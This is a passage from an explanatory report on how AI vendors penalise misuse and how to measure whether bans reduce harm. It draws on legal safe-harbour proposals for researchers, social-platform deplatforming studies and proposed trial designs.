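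In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, one of the proposers said that about 350 researchers had signed an open letter supporting the safe harbor. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to the US Congress in June 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Since then, there has been more progress on protecting researchers from lawsuits than on protecting their accounts.

The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 against prosecuting good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security faults, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, may not be doing security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming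 from the Copyright Office* also concludes that good-faith AI research still lacks a clear legal safe harbour, because some techniques may violate copyright or anti-hacking laws.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them. The framework is voluntary and covers only systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne names Anthropic among its customers, but customers do not have to adopt the framework. HackerOne's announcement does not mention account suspensions, which an automated detector can impose before anyone has considered whether the research was authorised.

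*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside checks on AI companies, recommends protecting researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions if they disclose faults responsibly and avoid taking sensitive data. Somebody could check afterwards whether they had met these conditions. Companies could promise this protection in their own terms without waiting for a law. To make the promise work, they would also have to mark researchers' accounts so that a human reviews any flag before it triggers a ban. The complaints from OpenAI's approved cybersecurity users, if accurate, suggest that approval alone does not ensure such a review.

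## Measuring whether misuse fell

The number of accounts a vendor bans measures how much it enforces its rules, not how much harm it prevents. Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026, and the cause could be more misuse, better detection, stricter rules or more fake accounts.

| What changed | People misusing the service | Accounts they use | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
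| Nothing | 100,000 | 100,000 | 40% | 40,000 |
| More misuse | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 |
| Stricter rules | 100,000, plus 100,000 whose use was previously allowed | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 |
| More fake accounts | 100,000 | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 |

A rise in bans can result from better detection or from more misuse, and the number of bans alone doesn't show which. A fall in bans may mean only that people have learned to avoid detection, as may a fall in the strikes Tesla gives inattentive drivers.

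Ban counts also depend on which rules a company enforces most. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared Twitter accounts' odds of suspension, controlling for their other posts and account features. The odds were about 4.6 times as high for accounts that had posted scams or adult content as for neutral accounts, but 1.7 times as high for those that had posted hate speech. Suspension counts would therefore probably understate hate speech relative to scams and adult content.

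### Outcomes worth measuring

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat violations | Share of penalised people who break the rules again within, say, 90 days | Falls if people learn to hide their misuse |
| Time until return | Days between a ban and the same person's next account | Includes only the returns that the vendor recognises |
| Harm per active user | Harmful requests, weighted by severity, per 10,000 active users | Falls if many honest users join |
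| Displacement | Share of banned people who continue on another service or their own machine | The vendor can rarely observe it |
| Harm outside the service | Fraud losses, malware infections, attacks | Has many causes besides this vendor's product |

The vendor should count people rather than accounts where it can, because otherwise a banned user who returns under another identity looks like one person who stopped and another who started. It should also publish total harm alongside harm per user. If a service grows from 10 million to 20 million users and still receives 5,000 harmful requests a day, the rate halves but the public is no safer.

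A vendor can measure misuse separately from enforcement by taking a random sample of all requests, flagged or not, and having reviewers judge them by the same criteria every year. If one request in 1,000 is misuse, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Reviewing that sample would take about 830 hours at 30 seconds a request. For rarer misuse, the vendor can take more of the sample from requests that the detector rates as risky and then adjust the estimate to account for this. The reviewers will read many innocent people's requests, so the vendor should remove names first and keep the sample no larger than necessary.

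### Displacement in numbers

Suppose a vendor bans 1,000 people who each commit one harmful act a month with its product. Afterwards, 400 return under new accounts, 300 move to another service and 300 stop. Harmful acts on the vendor's service fall by 60%, from 1,000 to 400 a month. Across both services, they fall by 30%, to 700 a month.

The 30% figure assumes that people who move to another service do as much harm there as before. They may do less if that service has a weaker model, or more if it has weaker safeguards.

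| Harm per person who moves, compared with before | Total harmful acts a month | Fall the vendor sees | Fall in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 550 | 60% | 45% |
| The same | 700 | 60% | 30% |
| One and a half times | 850 | 60% | 15% |
| Double | 1,000 | 60% | None |
| Triple | 1,300 | 60% | A 30% rise |

If a share *r* of banned people return, a share *m* move elsewhere, and each person who moves does *k* times as much harm as before, total harm falls by 1 − *r* − *km*. A vendor can estimate *r* from its own records, but it needs outside information to estimate *m* and *k*.

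These figures are right only if everyone who stopped did so because of the bans. If 200 of the 1,000 would have stopped anyway, there would have been 800 harmful acts a month without bans, so the bans reduced the total by 12.5%, to 700. This problem is common because vendors tend to catch people when their misuse is at its worst. Someone who has had an unusually bad week will probably behave better the next week, even without a penalty. The vendor therefore needs a comparison group. The example also leaves out people who behave better because they saw others banned, which would make the bans more effective than they look.

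### What happened on platforms that banned people

The best evidence comes from social platforms, where researchers can read what people post before and after a ban. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment but left their members' accounts open, so the case resembles withdrawing a feature more than closing an account. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied two of these forums: r/fatpeoplehate, whose members ridiculed overweight people, and a racist forum. It matched each member with a user of similar forums that Reddit had not closed who had a similar account age, number of posts and votes received.

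After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched users, so about half of those who left would probably have left anyway. Among the members who stayed, use of words from a hand-checked list of hate terms fell by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum, relative to the matched users. With a longer, software-generated list, the falls were 82% and 59%. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the forums that these members moved to.

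Part of the fall was automatic, because the figures from before the ban included posts in the forums that Reddit closed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, make this objection and avoid the problem in their own study of about 2,000 forums that Reddit closed in June 2020. They looked only at comments outside the banned forums and compared former members with other users. The members' comments there contained about 20% fewer slurs after the ban, and the most active members commented 10% more. The two studies covered different bans, in 2015 and 2020, and used different word lists, but much of the gap between 80% and 20% may come from whether they counted comments in the banned forums.

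An AI vendor could easily make the same mistake by switching off a feature and then counting misuse of that feature, which will have fallen by 100%. It should instead look at what the penalised users do with the rest of the service.

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts for spreading misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) evaluated the bans using a panel of more than 500,000 American users. The 1,361 panel members whom Twitter banned had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. Bans can greatly reduce harm when a few people cause much of it, provided those people stay away.

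The users who remained also shared less misinformation. Danelski (2024), in *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*, reports that people who had followed the banned accounts went from sharing more misleading links than the panel average to sharing fewer. The number of panel members spreading the QAnon conspiracy theory fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks, partly because some left by choice. But Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection*, report that the researchers could not reliably say how much of the fall the bans caused, because the riot and news about it were changing what people posted at the same time.

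The results look worse over a longer period. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that the accounts Twitter had targeted in January 2021 posted less afterwards. But posts from these accounts, and from accounts with similar politics, spread further and linked to less reliable sources.

Broniatowski and colleagues also examined Twitter's strike scheme, which from March 2021 gave accounts that repeatedly posted medical misinformation increasingly severe warnings and removed them after five strikes. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics then produced a smaller share of tweets about vaccines than earlier trends predicted, but received about 40% more retweets per follower. The share of vaccine tweets from vaccine-sceptical communities as a whole rose from about 25% before Twitter's new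 policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. The researchers do not attribute this to the policies, because the vaccines were arriving at the same time. Still, if Twitter had counted only posts by the most prominent sceptics, it could have reported success while the sceptical communities' share of vaccine tweets grew.

### People who moved or came back

Three studies of people who moved to other sites reached different conclusions, largely because the people had different places to go. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Between the 120 days before the move and the 120 days after, daily posts fell by about 55% for the r/The_Donald community, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and by about 73% for r/Incels, a misogynistic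 forum.

After The_Donald moved to a new site, the share of posts that software rated toxic rose by about 42% among those that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats. If this increase had applied to every post, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 36%, because there were far fewer posts.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also matched 8,651 usernames across Reddit and The_Donald's new site. The users who had been in the most active quarter on Reddit posted about 75% less after the move, while those in the least active quarter posted roughly twice as much. The researchers took this as a sign that the move had not energised a dedicated core. But users chosen for unusually high or low activity tend to return toward their usual level later, so part of this pattern would appear without any ban.

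How many people move depends on how much they value what they have lost. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, estimated that 4% of r/fatpeoplehate's users left Reddit and joined Voat, a similar site with almost no moderation, compared with 32% of users of a banned QAnon forum. Among those who joined Voat, the share of messages that were toxic rose from 29% to 36% for r/fatpeoplehate users and from 21% to 30% for QAnon users. QAnon users who completely left Reddit stayed about as active as before.

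Shutting down Parler, a social network popular with the far right, produced no clear overall benefit. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites, using data from panels of people paid to let a research company track their devices.

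| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

Looking only at its own service, Amazon would have seen a complete success. The panels showed the displacement because they covered many sites, including Telegram, and recorded reading as well as posting. A study that follows people to only one successor site will miss those who went elsewhere.

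The best data on banned people who return to the same service come from Wikipedia. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) identified 8,551 people or groups who had opened a new account after a ban and been banned again. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days, but the standard deviation of the delay was 255 days. A vendor that stopped looking after a week would miss nearly half of these returns.

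The new accounts typically lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 for the old ones, which suggests that Wikipedia's moderators recognised many returning users quickly. But 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the accounts they replaced, and many people kept returning. The data contained 32,661 returns, or almost four per offender, before Niverthi and colleagues limited it to each offender's first return.

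These figures cover only the evaders Wikipedia caught, so they don't measure what share of banned users return. They omit people who came back and behaved well, and people who misbehaved unnoticed. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit figure that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. In the earlier example, a vendor that recognised 10% of its 400 returning users would think that 96% of the people it banned had gone. Measuring misuse across the whole service avoids this error, because any misuse by the other 360 still counts towards the total.

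### Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

Social platforms can reduce harm by taking away someone's audience. A person who moves from Twitter to a small fringe site may be just as hateful there, but fewer people will read their posts. Someone who uses an AI model to write malware needs no audience, and loses very little by switching to another model if it is good enough. Bans would therefore probably be less effective against this kind of misuse than the platform studies suggest.

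Frequency also matters less for AI misuse than for hateful posts. A 90% fall in hateful posts is a large improvement, but the same fall in requests for help with a weapon may achieve nothing if one of the remaining requests succeeds. On the other hand, somebody who misused a chatbot out of curiosity may not bother to find another, while people who join a forum partly for company may follow their friends to a new site. How these differences balance out probably varies by type of misuse.

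No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed users of an AI service after a warning, suspension or ban to see what they did next. The driver-lockout research is closer in one respect, because it recorded how people used a product that penalised them, but those drivers could not open a new account.

### Three designs a vendor could use

Vendors could fill much of this gap with data they already hold. The easiest design compares accounts just above and just below the threshold for a penalty. Suppose a vendor suspends every account whose risk score reaches 90 out of 100. Accounts that score 89 are very similar to those that score 90, except that they stay open. If 24% of the accounts just below the threshold violate the rules in the following months, and 18% of those just above it do, the suspension probably prevented repeat violations by about six of every 100 accounts.

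The vendor should start counting a suspended user's misuse when the suspension ends, because nobody can misuse a suspended account. It should then follow the other accounts over the same dates. The comparison fails if staff decide borderline cases by judgement or if users can see their scores and stop just below the threshold. It also doesn't show how a suspension would affect the worst offenders, whose scores are far above 90. A strike limit makes a poor threshold because a user with five strikes may differ considerably from one with four.

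Di Lizia and Shevchenko describe a 2023 study by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, which compared posts just above and below Facebook's threshold for moderation. Users whose posts were moderated were less likely to break Facebook's rules afterwards, but only for a time. An AI vendor that measured the effect after one week could easily mistake a temporary improvement for a permanent one.

The second option is to introduce a penalty in stages. Suppose a vendor starts suspending repeat offenders in one group of countries in March and in another group in June. By May, harmful requests per 10,000 active users have fallen from 50 to 35 in the first group and from 50 to 45 in the second. The fall of five in the second group had some other cause, so the vendor can attribute only ten of the first group's fall of 15 to the suspensions.

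Comparing countries where the penalty has begun with countries where it has not works only if misuse would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. The vendor should choose at random which countries go first, and must measure misuse with the same detector in both groups. Misusers may also sign up from a country where the penalty has not begun, which would make the penalty look more effective than it is. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite a study by Thomas and Wahedi of what happened when Facebook removed hate groups' leaders at different times. After the removals, the groups' audiences saw and produced less hateful content.

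A vendor can measure the effect of suspensions most clearly by assigning them at random. When people commit a minor violation, it could give a random half of them a warning and the other half a three-day suspension, then compare how many in each group violate the rules again. If 20% of warned users do so, the vendor would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 15% among suspended users, and about 6,000 to detect a fall to 18%. Large AI services should have enough minor violations for this.

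Small trials can easily mislead. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments. One analysis of 185 of these people compared two versions of the conversation by whether moderators later acted against the person. The estimated difference was almost zero, but the margin of error was about 14 percentage points either way, so the true difference could have been large.

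A trial must count every user in the group the vendor assigned them to, including users who leave. Otherwise, if a suspension drives the most determined misusers to a competitor, it will seem to have reformed the users who remain. Reviewers should also judge later violations without knowing which penalty each user received.

The vendor should also test the wording of warnings and analyse different violations separately, because an average across all violations could hide that a warning works well for careless users and badly for malicious ones. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) cites evidence that users behave better after moderators explain why they removed a post. But *Who, Why, and How* (2026) found that after the most serious violations, messages could stop people from taking part but could not readily persuade them to return and follow the rules. Longer and more elaborate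 messages were linked to more resistance when the violation involved harmful or illegal content. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) notes that the effects of the same intervention can differ between users and that they change over time.

### Ethical limits

A vendor should assign penalties at random only when all of them are reasonable and it does not know which is better. Random assignment might be acceptable for password sharing, but not for planning an attack, because the people at risk have not agreed to take part. A vendor also should not withhold safety updates at random, since this could hurt other people who know nothing about the experiment.

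Some people in any trial will be innocent, so users should keep their right to appeal. Nobody should receive a harsher penalty than the published rules allow, and the simplest way to ensure that is to keep the existing penalty for one group and try a milder one on the other. The vendor should say in its terms that it tests different penalties, but it need not tell users which group they are in. An independent committee could approve the trial and stop it early if one group does much worse.

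Even a fair trial of penalties treats two people differently for the same offence, which some users will resent. But a vendor that gives everyone an untested penalty may be treating them all badly without finding out. Threshold comparisons raise fewer objections because they use penalties the vendor would have imposed anyway.

### What outside researchers would need

The Reddit studies were possible because an archive of public posts let researchers choose their own outcomes and check earlier work. Conversations with AI models are private, so outsiders depend on what the vendor releases. To judge whether a penalty worked, they would need at least:

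- the dates of all changes to the rules, detectors and penalties
- the number of people, as well as accounts, that the vendor warned, suspended and banned under each rule
- results from random samples of requests, including requests that no detector flagged
- anonymised records of each account's risk scores, penalties and later violations, with the same records for similar accounts that received no penalty
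- suspected links between new accounts and banned ones, and how confident the vendor is in each.

Researchers could do most of this work without reading conversations. They would need to read a small sample to check the vendor's labels, and could do so on the vendor's computers under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor should not be able to veto publication, or the public will mainly hear about penalties that worked.

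Even complete records from one vendor would not reveal displacement. Several vendors could let a trusted third party match scrambled account details and publish only totals, but this would miss people who changed their details or ran a model at home. Tracking volunteers' devices, as the Parler study did with two panels totaling 112,705 members, would work poorly for rare misuse. If one person in 1,000 misused AI, panels of that size would contain about 113 misusers, and in practice fewer, since people planning a crime seldom volunteer to be tracked.

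Vendors have little reason to release records that might show their penalties failing, so disclosing some of them may require a law. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends legislation requiring chatbot companies to be transparent, to build evidence and allow independent oversight. It also recommends reviewing the legislation's effects once it is in force.
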